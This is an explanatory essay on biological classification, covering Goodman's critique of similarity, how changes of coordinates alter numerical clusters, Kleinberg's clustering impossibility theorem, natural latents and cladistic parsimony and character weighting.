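In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Goodman (1972) drew a sweeping conclusion from the same arithmetic, calling similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". He gave the count of $2^{n-2}$ shared properties, then considered counting only the important ones. He objected that importance is "a highly volatile matter, varying with every shift of context and interest". At an airport check-in, a bystander may sort the luggage by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers about who owns it and where it is going. In another example, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds bright red liquid. The colourless pair look most alike, but one is water and the other hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is dyed water. A thirsty person who knows this will group the red glass with the colourless glass of water.

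He compared similarity with motion. Saying that two things are similar is incomplete until one says in what respect, just as saying that something moves is incomplete until one says relative to what. But while naming a frame of reference completes the statement about motion, naming the respect makes the word "similar" unnecessary. Instead of saying that two animals are similar in having feathers, one can say that they both have feathers.

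Another of his arguments bears on the pheneticists' promise that overall similarity would support predictions. Suppose several measurements fall on a straight line. Wherever the next one lands, some curve will pass through it and all the earlier points, so the new point is always like the old ones in some way. Sneath expected organisms that agree on a hundred characters to agree on the next one. For that to be a definite prediction, he needed some limit on which characters could come next.

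Goodman's coloured discs suggest that a taxonomist could not start from likeness judged by eye and read the characters off it afterwards. One disc is half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour is common to all three. Somebody who knew only which pairs were alike could not tell these discs from three that were all red.

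James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, in a 2008 book on biodiversity that Blumson quotes, followed Goodman and called classification by overall similarity "hopeless". They wrote that if any characteristic may count, a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee are all equally similar. Their conclusion goes further than the theorem allows, since no pheneticist ever let every characteristic count. Sokal and Sneath used short lists that specialists had drawn up, and on such lists bees do resemble one another more than they resemble flies. The theorem does refute one reason for trusting the result, the idea that equal weighting brings no prior judgement to the data. Without some prior judgement about characters, there would have been no groups to find. The theorem doesn't settle whether some of those judgements are better than others.

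### Limits on what counts

One reply to Goodman is that the world contains only a few real properties, and that "both or neither" isn't one of them. David Lewis pointed to physics, which has a short list of properties such as charge and mass. But ordinary objects seldom resemble one another in such properties, and a taxonomist would have little use for them.

Blumson argues that it is surprisingly hard to state a rule that makes the stock of properties sparse to the right degree. If the rule admits only properties that something actually has, every pair of things still shares the same number of properties, because the rule excludes only those that neither thing had. If it admits only complete descriptions, two different things share nothing, so every pair is equally unlike.

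The philosopher David Armstrong proposed a middle position. He counted "feathered and winged" as a real property if "feathered" and "winged" are both real and something has both, but he rejected "or" combinations. Blumson, following John Bacon, shows that this position fails. "Feathered" is logically equivalent to "feathered, or feathered and winged", which is an "or" combination of two supposedly real properties. Armstrong's rule forbids this unless the two are one property. The same argument applies to "winged", so being feathered and being winged are the same property, and each thing has only one property. Armstrong's defenders could deny that logically equivalent descriptions pick out the same property. But then a triangle's having three angles and its having three sides would count as two similarities, which is the same problem as with the radius and the diameter.

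Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties and weight them. A property with "and" in it should weigh at least as much as its parts, and one with "or" in it no more than its parts. "Both or neither" is an "or" combination, so it can have almost no weight. A sparse list is then the special case in which every weight is 1 or 0. A taxonomist's matrix fits this description fairly well, since every character left off the list has a weight of zero. Philosophers disagree about whether such weights measure something in nature, as Lewis thought, or the interests of whoever is comparing, as Goodman did. Their disagreement resembles the one between Mayr and the pheneticists, and Blumson's rules for "and" and "or" don't settle it or determine whether feathers should outweigh a four-chambered heart.

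Psychologists have instead looked for the limits in how people compare things. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, took Goodman's attack seriously but argued that the act of comparing two things systematically fixes which respects matter. They cited a study in which people judged a snake and a raccoon much more alike when the context was pets than when there was no context. In another, small children who saw an object and were asked to find "another wug" relied more on shape than children asked to find "another one". Such judgements shift with context, as Goodman said, but they do so predictably, which may be enough for a science of how people judge similarity.

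It is less useful to a taxonomist, who wants to know how bees are related, not how they seem to people. Expertise doesn't necessarily close this gap. Medin and colleagues report that beginners sort physics problems by surface features, while experts sort them by the principles needed to solve them. This resembles Mayr's case for the trained eye, but the physicists' principles had passed tests unrelated to sorting problems, and Mayr's weights had no comparable check.

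Medin and colleagues also note that critics might suspect a "hidden contract" in similarity experiments. Experimenters and participants may notice the same features because both are human, which could make similarity look more stable than it is. Taxonomists often learn which characters to use from the same teachers and textbooks, so when two of them independently draw up similar lists for the same bees, they may agree partly because of their shared training.

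## How the choice of coordinates changes the clusters

Taxonomists who agree on a list of characters can still disagree about similarity, because the same measurements can be written down in different ways. In an invented example, animal A is 10 cm long and weighs 1 kg, B is 13 cm long and weighs 1 kg, and C is 10 cm long and weighs 3 kg. If the coordinates are length in centimetres and mass in kilograms, A is 3 from B and 2 from C, so its nearest neighbour is C. If mass is in units of 100 grams instead, A is still 3 from B but 20 from C, so its nearest neighbour is B.

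### Mixing the axes

Changing units only stretches an axis, but a taxonomist can also mix axes, often without noticing. One taxonomist might measure a lizard's head and trunk, while another measures its head and total length (head plus trunk). Each can calculate the other's measurements, so both have the same information. Suppose lizard Q's head and trunk are each 3 mm longer than lizard P's, while lizard R's head is 3 mm longer than P's and its trunk is 3 mm shorter. By the first taxonomist's measurements, Q and R are both about 4.2 mm from P. By the second's, Q is about 6.7 mm from P but R is only 3 mm away, because R and P have the same total length.

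Both kinds of change are affine maps. An affine map multiplies the list of measurements *x* by a matrix *M* and adds a fixed shift *b*:

$$x' = Mx + b$$

If *M* is invertible, anyone can recover the old measurements from the new ones. Replacing mass with "twice the length plus three times the mass" is one such map, and it makes B and C the closest pair.

| Coordinates | A to B | A to C | B to C | Closest pair |
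| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length (cm), mass (kg) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | A and C |
| Length (cm), mass (100 g) | 3.0 | 20.0 | 20.2 | A and B |
| Length (cm), 2 × length + 3 × mass (kg) | 6.7 | 6.0 | 3.0 | B and C |

This works for any three points that are not in a line. Two sides of the triangle, drawn as arrows from A, form a set of axes, so exactly one matrix sends them to any other two arrows that aren't parallel. An affine map can therefore turn any triangle into any other. If all such maps are allowed, there is no fact about which two of the three animals are closest.

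Even with many animals, the choice of coordinates can determine the clusters if there are more characters than animals. Michener and Sokal scored 98 bees on 122 characters. An invertible affine map could rearrange those 98 points to give any phenogram, unless some bees' scores were exact combinations of other bees' scores.

With many animals and few characters, some facts do survive. A fourth animal, 11 cm long and weighing 1.5 kg, lies inside the triangle ABC and stays inside it under every affine map. If two dense clouds of points have a gap between them, the width of the gap relative to the width of the clouds in the same direction survives too. (Comparisons of neural networks face the same difficulty, since two networks can hold the same information along different axes.)

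A zoologist doesn't have to allow every affine map, and may have good reasons to prefer mass to "twice the length plus three times the mass" as a coordinate. Those reasons then help determine the groups, whereas the pheneticists had wanted the calculation alone to determine them.

### Standardizing each character

The usual remedy for arbitrary units is to divide each character by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread, so that the unit cancels out. For the three animals, this puts A exactly as far from B as from C, at a distance of 2.12.

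Standardizing makes the similarity of two animals depend on which other animals are in the study, so adding a fourth animal can break the tie. If the fourth is 30 cm long and weighs 1 kg, lengths become so spread out that a difference of 3 cm adds little to the distance, and A is 0.36 from B and 2.31 from C. If the fourth is instead 10 cm long and weighs 9 kg, A is 2.31 from B and 0.61 from C.

*A Review of Classification* (Cormack, 1971) found that some statisticians divided each variable by its standard deviation, its range or some measure of its importance, while others left the data alone. The large computer packages usually left the decision to the user. Cormack condemned the growing tendency to treat numerical taxonomy as "a satisfactory alternative to clear thinking". One of his complaints was that standardizing can remove real differences in scale. If leg length varies by centimetres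 and bristle length by hundredths of a millimetre, standardizing gives them equal influence, although the variation in bristle length may be mostly measurement error.

He also repeated Fleiss and Zubin's objection that characters ought to be scaled by their spread within each cluster but in practice are scaled by their spread over the whole sample. Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of two species whose average wing lengths differ by 10 mm, and wing length has a standard deviation of 1 mm within each species. The gap raises the standard deviation over the whole sample to 5.1 mm. A second character has the same average in both species and a standard deviation of 1 mm, so it doesn't help to separate them. Before standardizing, the gap in wing length is ten times the spread of the second character, but afterwards it is only about twice that. Standardizing thus reduces a character's weight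 because it separates the groups well, and the taxonomist cannot use the spread within each group before finding the groups.

### Correlation instead of distance

Some pheneticists preferred the correlation between two animals to the distance between them, because correlation ignores overall size. But correlation still depends on the units. With mass in kilograms, each of the three animals has a larger number for length than for mass, so every pair is perfectly correlated. With mass in units of 100 grams, B has a larger number for length (13 against 10) and C has a larger number for mass (30 against 10), so B and C are perfectly negatively correlated. A has 10 for both, so its correlation with the others is undefined.

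Two characters are too few to test correlation fairly, but the problem remains even with a hundred characters. The calculation compares an animal's score on one character with its score on another, which makes very little sense for a mixture of lengths, masses and colour codes, though it does for bone lengths in millimetres. Cormack notes that even reversing a code can change the result, as when one taxonomist scores hairiness from 0 to 5 and another scores bareness.

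Cormack also cites a test by the statistician David Wishart in which correlation failed to distinguish four well-separated groups of artificial data. Wishart then wanted correlation barred from further use. The test is weaker evidence than it sounds because the data had only two variables. With two variables, a correlation can only be +1, −1 or undefined, so it could hardly have told four groups apart.

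### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, deals with units and mixed axes together. It uses the covariance matrix *S*, a table of how much each character varies and how each pair of characters varies together. The squared distance between *x* and *y* is

$$D^2 = (x-y)^{T} S^{-1} (x-y)$$

A difference counts for less in a direction in which the animals vary a lot. If head and trunk usually grow together, a lizard that is larger in both is less unusual than one with a large head and a small trunk. An affine map changes *x* − *y* to *M*(*x* − *y*) and *S* to *MSM*ᵀ, and every *M* cancels when these are substituted into the formula.

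When the Mahalanobis distance is computed from the three animals themselves, however, it is √6, or about 2.45, for every pair. The distances must be equal because affine maps can make any pair the closest, and the Mahalanobis distance computed this way doesn't change under affine maps. The ugly duckling theorem also makes every pair equally similar, but by counting every property rather than by allowing every set of axes.

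The distances differ with a larger sample, but Cormack describes two objections to taking *S* from the sample as a whole. First, most of the correlation between characters probably comes from the clusters, so correcting for it removes the evidence the taxonomist is looking for. Second, characters may be correlated differently in different clusters, in which case no single *S* is right for all of them.

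Mahalanobis distance works best when the units are populations with several specimens from each. The taxonomist can then calculate *S* from the variation within populations and use it to compare them. But somebody must already have sorted the specimens into populations. For single specimens, Cormack thought the method was circular, because the taxonomist needs the right distances to find the clusters but can't calculate those distances without knowing the clusters.

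Rohlf proposed a way round this in 1970. His procedure builds clusters step by step and measures the distance to a new specimen relative to the variation within the cluster already formed. The result does not depend on the axes, but the distance from one specimen to another may differ from the distance in the other direction. In 1967, Friedman and Rubin had scored whole partitions of the data by comparing the variation between clusters with the variation within them, using only scores that no linear change of coordinates could alter. Cormack points out that such scores leave no way to define the similarity of two individuals. Using them therefore means giving up the measurements that numerical taxonomy began with.

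### Fitting a mixture of Gaussians

A mixture model makes the same concession and turns it into a method. It treats the sample as a blend of several groups, each of which forms a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, cloud of points. If group *g* makes up a share $p_g$ of the population and has centre $\mu_g$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_g$, the density of points at *x* is

$$h(x) = \sum_{g} p_g\, \phi(x; \mu_g, \Sigma_g)$$

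where $\phi$ is the Gaussian density. "Full covariance" means that each cloud may be stretched and tilted in its own way. A computer looks for the shares, centres and shapes that make the observed data most probable, and then assigns each animal to the group with the largest term in the sum.

These assignments do not change under an affine map. The map transforms the clouds along with the points, and it divides all the densities at a point by the same number, so the largest term stays the largest. Nobody has to choose between units, or between trunk length and total length. Mixture models also get around Cormack's circle in practice. They guess the groups, estimate their shapes, reassign the animals, and repeat until little changes.

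The method needs a great deal of data. With 122 characters, each cloud has 7,503 separate variances and covariances, far too many to estimate from 98 bees. Even with fewer characters, a cloud can shrink onto a handful of points, and the calculated probability of the data then grows without limit. Programs prevent this by restricting the clouds' shapes, but a restriction such as "no cloud may be more than ten times as long as it is wide" makes the result depend on the axes again. Roberto Rocci and colleagues avoid this dependence by stating the restriction relative to a matrix computed from the data, which works if applying an affine map to the data transforms the matrix in the corresponding way.

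Changes of coordinates that are not affine can still change the clusters. For example, biologists often record the logarithm of mass, because a difference of 100 grams matters much more in mice than in cattle. Taking logarithms can make a lopsided cloud of data points symmetrical, so a program might find two groups in a species when it uses masses in kilograms but only one when it uses their logarithms.

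Not everyone wants clusters that are fully independent of the choice of axes. *Model-Based Clustering with Determinant-and-Shape Constraints* cites a study of social stratification by Hennig and Liao (the statistician Christian Hennig, not the founder of cladistics) as a case where this independence is not the most convenient property. The original scales sometimes carry information worth keeping.

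### The shortest description

Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, also gave up measuring similarity between individuals. They judged a classification by how briefly it lets somebody record the data. Someone sending all the measurements to a colleague in code could list every number separately, or could first describe some classes, then name each animal's class and state how the animal differs from what is typical of that class. If the classes are good, the differences are small and the message is shorter.

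In an efficient code, an item with probability *p* takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. Naming a class that contains half the animals therefore costs one bit, and naming one that contains an eighth of them costs three. The total to minimize is

$$\text{length} = \text{length(classes)} + \text{length(data, given the classes)}$$

Each extra class makes the second part shorter and the first part longer. A class is worth adding only if the total gets shorter, so the method itself determines the number of classes. With a phenogram, the taxonomist had to choose the number by deciding how high to draw a line across the tree.

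Wallace and Boulton ran their program, Snob, on about thirty measurements of 217 fur seal skulls from what zoologists then counted as six species, without data on the animals' sex or origin. It found seven classes, which corresponded fairly closely to the males and females of the better-represented species. It did not separate *Arctocephalus pusillus* from *A. doriferus* and divided those skulls only by sex. Zoologists now treat the two as subspecies of a single species, which fits this result. The program also put seven young males of another species in with the females, whom they resembled. The classes were real and useful for describing skulls, but a taxonomist does not want males and females of one species in separate taxa. The shortest description of the skulls doesn't show which divisions are between species and which are between the sexes.

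The same paper works out what a pheneticist implicitly assumes by using ordinary distance to group animals around central points. The procedure amounts to fitting a mixture in which the characters are uncorrelated within each class, the spread is the same for every character and every class, and all classes are equally common. A pheneticist who measures mass in kilograms rather than units of 100 grams is therefore making a claim about how much animals of one kind vary in mass compared with length. That claim can be right or wrong, so it is easier to discuss than a bare choice of units.

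Snob drops the assumptions of equal spread and equal abundance, and changing a character's unit does not affect its results. It still assumes that characters are uncorrelated within a class, so mixing the axes can still change the clusters. If head and trunk length vary independently in a species of lizard, head length and total length will be correlated, and the program might divide the species into several classes to account for the correlation. Recording one fact as six characters also still inflates its influence. Wallace and Dowe (2000), in *MML clustering of multi-state, Poisson, von Mises circular and Gaussian distributions*, describe a later version of Snob that kept the assumption of uncorrelated characters, along with early work on relaxing it.

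### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Suppose that everyone has somehow agreed on the distances. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved that this still leaves a problem. He considered any rule that takes the distances between a set of points and divides the points into groups, and he set three conditions:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same number does not change the groups.
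- Richness: for every way of dividing the points, some set of distances makes the rule produce it.
- Consistency: if points in the same group move closer together or stay put, and points in different groups move further apart or stay put, the groups do not change.

No rule satisfies all three. If one did, then by richness some set of distances would make it put every animal in its own group, and another set would make it put all the animals together. We can multiply the second set by a number large enough that each distance exceeds the corresponding distance in the first. By scale invariance, the rule should still put all the animals together. But compared with the first set, animals in different groups have only moved further apart, so by consistency the rule should also keep each animal in its own group, which is a contradiction.

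Rules that satisfy any two of the conditions are easy to find. For example, one clustering procedure joins groups by their closest members, and the condition it fails depends on when it stops. If it stops at a fixed number of groups, it fails richness. If it stops at a fixed distance, it fails scale invariance, and if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance, it fails consistency. All three stopping rules are reasonable ways to decide where to draw the line across a phenogram.

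Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), replied that the problem was how Kleinberg had stated consistency. If six clusters are arranged in three pairs, the points can move in a way that consistency permits and end up as three tight, distant clumps, each made of two old clusters. The six clusters are no worse than before, but three now describe the data better, and a sensible rule should be able to switch to three. Ackerman and Ben-David therefore applied the conditions to scores of clustering quality instead of to clustering rules. Their version of consistency requires only that moving the points this way never lowers the old clustering's score, so another clustering's score can rise more.

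All three conditions are then compatible. One score that meets them is computed by choosing a representative for each cluster, dividing every other point's distance to the nearest representative by its distance to the next nearest, and averaging the results. In *Clustering Redemption*, Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018) kept rules rather than scores, but required the groups to stay the same only if the best number of groups has not changed. Under this weaker requirement, joining groups by their closest members meets all three conditions. The popular *k*-means method, which groups points around their averages, also meets them if the clusters are of similar size and each point is more than 5.3 times as far from any other centre as from its own.

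These replies seem convincing, and the theorem does not show that clustering is impossible. But the repaired conditions are so weak that two people can accept all of them and still prefer different groups. Ackerman and Ben-David give another score that satisfies the conditions but favours long chains of neighbours over compact clusters. The conditions also take the table of distances as given. Kleinberg's scale invariance covers multiplying every distance by the same factor, but not changing the unit of mass while keeping the unit of length.

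### Is the metric arbitrary?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* imagines a space with at least one dimension for every characteristic of an object. A robin is a point in this space, and birds form a cluster with robins and sparrows near the centre and penguins further out. Some dimensions are redundant. For example, mass, volume and density are all included, although any two determine the third. Yudkowsky chose a metric for the distances between birds that matches, as closely as possible, how similar the birds seem to people. Such a metric cannot show that the cluster would exist for a creature with different perceptions.

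Zack Davis, whose essay on dolphins used the same picture, raised this problem in an online exchange with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Davis had been judging categories by squared error, the sum of squared distances from the centre of the cluster, and admitted that he had no proof that this was the right measure. He gave the example that 2 is closer to 3 than to 12,342 if whole numbers are compared by size, but closer to 12,342 if they are compared only by whether they are even. He wondered whether some deeper theorem would explain why it is useful to picture things as points in space, and would show that the choice of metric is as arbitrary as the base of a logarithm.

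Wentworth broadly agreed, and proposed that the members of a good cluster are independent of one another given a summary of the cluster. Suppose a zoologist knows nothing about a species of beetle and measures one specimen. The measurement helps to predict the next specimen, because it says something about the species. Once the zoologist knows the average and the spread of the whole species, one more beetle gives no further help with the next. If the summary is $\theta$ and the members are $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

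$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid \theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \theta)$$

Wentworth regarded this kind of clustering as a special case of searching for parts of the world that are independent given some summary of them. For a Gaussian cluster, the summary is the mean and the variance. He later developed the general idea into the theory of natural latents.

The condition does not use a distance, which makes it an advance over the remedies that taxonomists tried. If two beetles are independent given the summary, they remain independent when the zoologist changes the units, mixes the axes or takes logarithms. Snob's assumption is instead about independence between the characters of a single animal, and mixing the axes can destroy that independence.

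But independence alone is too easy to achieve. A summary that lists every measurement of every beetle leaves nothing to predict, and it would work just as well for a "cluster" of beetles and bicycles. The summary also has to be much smaller than the data, and choosing a small summary can make the clusters depend on the coordinates again. For example, the mean and variance of mass summarize the data differently from the mean and variance of its logarithm, and a cluster may be Gaussian in mass but not in log mass, or the reverse. Wentworth noted that clustering methods usually add assumptions about the form of the clusters.

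Davis then asked where the features come from. He listed ten pairs of numbers and imagined an AI system that had received them as sensor data. He could see how the system might detect that the points fit a single Gaussian cloud and form a concept for it. But a line of Python code had generated the numbers already sorted into pairs, whereas a real system would start with a mass of camera pixels. He asked whether it would be enough to look for whatever transformations of the pixels reveal patterns of independence.

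Wentworth answered that this was roughly right. The system looks for features that make parts of the image independent of one another, then for higher-level features that do the same for the first features, and so on. Another participant suggested a causal version, in which the system explains correlated observations by positing a hidden common cause and uses that cause as a feature or a cluster. Wentworth agreed that this was much the same idea. The participant also suspected that people are born with many rules about which features to look for, and gave the example of pi-GAN, an image-generating program that learns three-dimensional scenes from flat pictures only because its designers built in the assumption that pictures come from such scenes.

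Wentworth's answer replaces a fixed list of features with a search, but it doesn't guarantee that two systems with different built-in assumptions will find the same features. The search also has to start from variables that somebody chose. A camera, for example, records a beetle's colour but not its weight, smell or DNA. Two species that differ only in their DNA may therefore form a single cluster in a set of photographs, however well the system chooses its features.

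## How cladistics groups organisms by descent

Numerical taxonomists kept looking for better ways to measure similarity, but Willi Hennig thought many similarities were not evidence that organisms were related, however well they were measured. Hennig, a fly specialist who described more than 750 species, began drafting his theory while the British held him as a prisoner of war. In an essay for Inference (2019), the cladist Andrew Brower counts the distinction between similarities that show relationship and those that don't among Hennig's most important and lasting insights.

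### Old states, new states and convergence

Hennig and Schlee (1978), in *Abriß der phylogenetischen Systematik*, start with one species splitting into two. Each feature of the ancestor either passes unchanged to both lines or changes in one of them. Two species that share a character state today may therefore both have kept an old state, which many of their other relatives also inherited. They may also have inherited a newer state that first appeared in a more recent ancestor that the two share, or the state may have arisen separately in each line (convergence).

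Only an inherited new state of a trait is evidence for a clade. Cladists call this a shared derived character, or synapomorphy. Sharing an old state shows only that those lineages have not changed. Feathers, for example, unite the birds, but as Brower points out, grouping organisms by their lack of feathers would put mammals, snakes, frogs and plants together.

Whether a state is old or new depends on the group under study. In an example from Hennig and Schlee, some species transfer sperm with a chitin pump, while related animals rely on muscle contractions. The pump is evidence that the species that have it form a clade. Within that clade, the pump is an old state, so it can't show which of those species are most closely related.

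### Choosing an outgroup

Cladists usually identify new states by comparing the group with an outgroup, a species or larger taxon outside it. A state that occurs in the group but not in the outgroup counts as derived. *Principles and Methods of Phylogenetic Systematics* (Brooks, Caira and colleagues, 1984) recommends using the group's closest relative as the outgroup, if it is known.

Suppose the outgroup for the invented lizard, crocodile and bird matrix is a salamander with none of the ten features. Then every 0 in the matrix is an old state and every 1 is a new one, and the matches between the animals divide as follows.

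| Pair | All matches | Old states | New states shared by all three | New states shared by this pair alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lizard and crocodile | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Crocodile and bird | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Lizard and bird | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Clustering joined the lizard to the crocodile because that pair had the most matches. Six of those seven matches exist only because the bird's lineage changed and the other two did not. The three new states that the crocodile shares with the bird are the only evidence in the matrix about which two animals are closest. If all three lineages had changed at the same rate, clustering would also have paired the crocodile with the bird.

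The Jaccard coefficient, which ignores shared absences, also joined the crocodile to the bird, because every absence in this matrix happens to be an old state. But an absence can also be a new, or derived, state. Snakes lack legs but descend from animals that had them, so a coefficient that ignored this absence would discard evidence.

### Counting the changes

With real organisms, new states often conflict, because some of them are convergent. Cladists then use parsimony, the rule that prefers the tree needing the fewest changes of character state. If $s_k(T)$ is the smallest number of changes that character *k* needs on tree *T*, and $w_k$ is the character's weight, the length of the tree is

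$$L(T) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(T)$$

Walter Fitch published a quick way to find $s_k(T)$ in 1971. His method works from the tips of the tree towards the root. Where two branches meet, it keeps any state they have in common. If they have none in common, it counts one change and keeps both possibilities. For character 2 on the tree that joins the lizard to the crocodile, the lizard has 0 and the crocodile has 1, so the method counts one change and keeps both states. The bird has 1, so only 1 is kept. The salamander has 0, so the method counts a second change.

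With equal weights, the three possible trees have these lengths:

| Closest pair | Character 1 | Characters 2 to 4 | Characters 5 to 10 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crocodile and bird | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Lizard and crocodile | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Lizard and bird | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 |

If the crocodile and the bird are each other's closest relatives, characters 2 to 4 could each have changed once, in the common ancestor of those two animals. On either of the other trees, each character must have changed twice, either by arising separately in the crocodile and the bird or by arising once and disappearing in the lizard. The method therefore groups the crocodile with the bird, reversing the result of clustering.

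Without the salamander as an outgroup, nobody could tell whether some of the animals gained characters 2 to 4 or the lizard lost them, and all three trees would need nine changes. The choice of outgroup can also alter the count. If one of those three characters is a four-chambered heart and the outgroup is a mouse, which also has one, the heart looks like an ancestral trait that the lizard lost. The best tree then leads by two changes instead of three. Cladists often use several outgroups for this reason.

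Checking every tree by hand is easy for three animals. The number of possible trees for *n* species is

$$\frac{(2n-3)!}{2^{n-2}(n-2)!}$$

which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts at 15 for four species and over 34 million for ten. For Michener and Sokal's 98 bees it has about 180 digits. Computer programs therefore search by trial and error, and with a large data set nobody can be certain that a program has found the shortest tree.

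### Flight as one character or six

The bird's six flight features add six changes to every tree, so they do not affect which tree is shortest. If a taxonomist records flight as a single character, the tree lengths are 5, 8 and 8. If the taxonomist divides it into sixty characters, they are 64, 67 and 67. The crocodile stays with the bird by three changes each time, whereas under simple matching the number of flight characters changed which animal it was grouped with. Mayr needed a specialist's judgement to set feathers aside when working out the crocodile's relatives, but parsimony does this automatically.

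This solves the weighting problem only for features that a single animal in the study has. Suppose the lizard and the crocodile also share two new states that the bird and the salamander lack. The tree that joins the crocodile to the bird now needs 14 changes, and the one that joins it to the lizard needs 15. If the taxonomist then records characters 2 to 4 as one character because they are all parts of one circulatory system, the lengths become 12 and 11, and the shorter tree joins the crocodile to the lizard. So where the evidence conflicts, which is where a taxonomist most needs help, it still matters how finely the animal is divided into characters.

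### Why prefer the shortest tree?

Hennig said biologists should presume that a shared new state is homologous unless there is evidence against it. He never discussed parsimony directly, as noted in a letter replying to Brower in Inference. James Farris, who had written some of the early programs for building trees, made the best-known argument that Hennig's method depends on parsimony.

Farris (1983), in *The Logical Basis of Phylogenetic Analysis*, observed that biologists cannot directly see whether a feature is a shared derived character. If they knew which features were, they could deduce the tree. In practice they have only candidates, some of which are convergent. Anyone who accepts a tree that conflicts with a candidate has to dismiss that candidate as convergent, usually without separate evidence. Farris thought that scientists should do this as little as possible, because a theory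 has no real connection with evidence if its supporters may dismiss any observation that conflicts with it.

Critics argued that minimizing convergence makes sense only if convergence is rare. Farris answered by comparing parsimony with fitting a straight line to scattered points. The usual method picks the line that minimizes the scatter around it, but it doesn't assume that the scatter is small.

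He also gave an example with three species, A, B and C, in which ten characters support joining A to B and one supports joining B to C. Suppose convergence is so common that ten of the eleven characters are misleading and only one is a true shared derived character. That one could be any of the eleven, so the odds are still ten to one in favour of joining A to B. If all eleven are convergent, the data are no evidence for any of the trees, and the shortest is no worse a choice than the others.

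The comparison with a fitted line answers the objection that minimizing something assumes it is rare. But the odds in the example depend on two conditions. First, the ten characters must be independent, as Farris stipulated. The convergent similarities between dolphins and sharks are not independent, because fast swimming explains them all. Second, convergence must not favour one wrong pair over the others. In 1978 Joseph Felsenstein had described conditions in which it does, so that parsimony picks the wrong tree.

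### Successive weighting

Farris thought some characters were better evidence than others. Parsimony can work with any character weights but doesn't determine what they should be. In *A successive approximations approach to character weighting* (1969), Farris had proposed getting the weights from the tree itself.

The procedure first gives every character equal weight and finds the shortest tree. It then measures how well each character fits that tree. One measure is the consistency index, the smallest number of changes the character could need on any tree divided by the number it needs on this one. A yes-or-no character that changes once scores 1, and one that changes four times scores 0.25. These scores help set new weights, which may give a different shortest tree, and the procedure repeats until the tree stops changing.

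Farris reasoned that reliable characters agree with one another because they all follow the same history, while unreliable characters each depart from it at random and would agree on a tree only by chance. In his computer simulations, the procedure could succeed even when unreliable characters heavily outnumbered reliable ones.

The obvious objection to reweighting is that it is circular, because the tree sets the weights and the weights then choose the tree. With only three animals it is circular, and reweighting confirms whichever tree was shorter at first. In the version of the example where the lengths were 14 and 15, the two characters that join the lizard to the crocodile each change twice on the shorter tree. If the consistency index is used as the weight, their weights drop to 0.5 and the tree's lead grows from one change to two. In the version where the lengths were 12 and 11, the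 other tree is shorter and the circulatory system is the character that conflicts with it, so that character's weight drops and the other tree extends its lead.

Larger studies can do better, because researchers can check that a character is reliable in one part of the tree before relying on it in another. Wenzel, an entomologist, defended successive weighting as consistent with cladistics because agreement among the characters determines the weights. But the method assumes that a character that fits the tree poorly among some species will also fit poorly among others. Arnold Kluge, who had used weights with Farris in 1969, later rejected this assumption.

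Kluge (1997), in *Sophisticated falsification and research cycles*, described a case in which two characters join species A to B and one joins B to C. Counted equally, the evidence favours A and B. But the first two characters have also changed several times in a distant part of the tree, so each has a consistency index of 0.25, while the third has an index of 0.5. Weighting the characters by this index ties the evidence, because of changes in species other than A, B and C. Kluge saw no reason why a character's changes in one part of the tree should count against it in another. His objection seems too strong as a general rule, since a feature that is easily lost in one family of beetles may well be easily lost in the next. But it does mean that the assumption that a character is similarly unreliable across the tree needs support from biology in each case.

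Pablo Goloboff's implied weighting, published in 1993, avoids the provisional tree. It scores every candidate tree by the fit that the characters have on that tree, using

$$\text{fit} = \frac{k+1}{k+1+s-m}$$

where *s* is the number of changes a character needs on the tree, *m* is the fewest it could need on any tree, and *k* is a constant. With *k* at 3, a character's first extra change reduces its fit by 0.2 and its second by only 0.13, so changes in characters that are already convergent matter less. This removes the circle, but somebody has to choose *k*. Kluge also objected that the method can prefer a tree with 19 changes to one with 18.

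*A new perspective on Icriomastax*, a study of crane flies, replies to such objections that equal weighting also rests on an assumption, that all characters are equally reliable. It tries eleven values of *k*. Ezcurra (2024), in *Exploring the effects of weighting against homoplasy in genealogies*, examined successive versions of fossil data sets. *Morphology of the maxilla informs about the type of predation strategy*, on a family of predatory dinosaurs, adopts implied weights partly because Ezcurra found them more accurate and precise than equal ones. Nobody knows the true tree for these fossils, so accuracy presumably means agreement with later versions of the data.

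### Reciprocal illumination

Sokal and Sneath's charge of circularity applied to the whole approach, since biologists infer a tree from characters and then use the tree to decide which characters are homologous. Hennig accepted this description and called the process reciprocal illumination. Like Hull, he thought the circularity was harmless, because the tree and the judgments about homology can correct each other.

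Birds and mammals both have four-chambered hearts, but most of their other characters imply that these hearts evolved separately. An anatomist can check this by comparing the hearts more closely. The main artery from the heart curves to the right in birds and to the left in mammals. This difference supports two origins, and it doesn't depend on how anyone drew the evolutionary tree. If the two hearts had matched in every detail, the anatomist would have had some reason to doubt the tree.

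Hennig and Schlee wanted biologists to continue in this way until every shared feature supported the same result, and they considered this requirement their method's decisive scientific advantage over others. Kluge likewise preferred re-examining characters to reweighting them. This reply is convincing when re-examination produces new observations. It gives less support to successive weighting, which reanalyses the same table of numbers. Even careful re-examination can be biased if anatomists check only the characters that disagree with the tree they favour.

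### What the taxonomist still chooses

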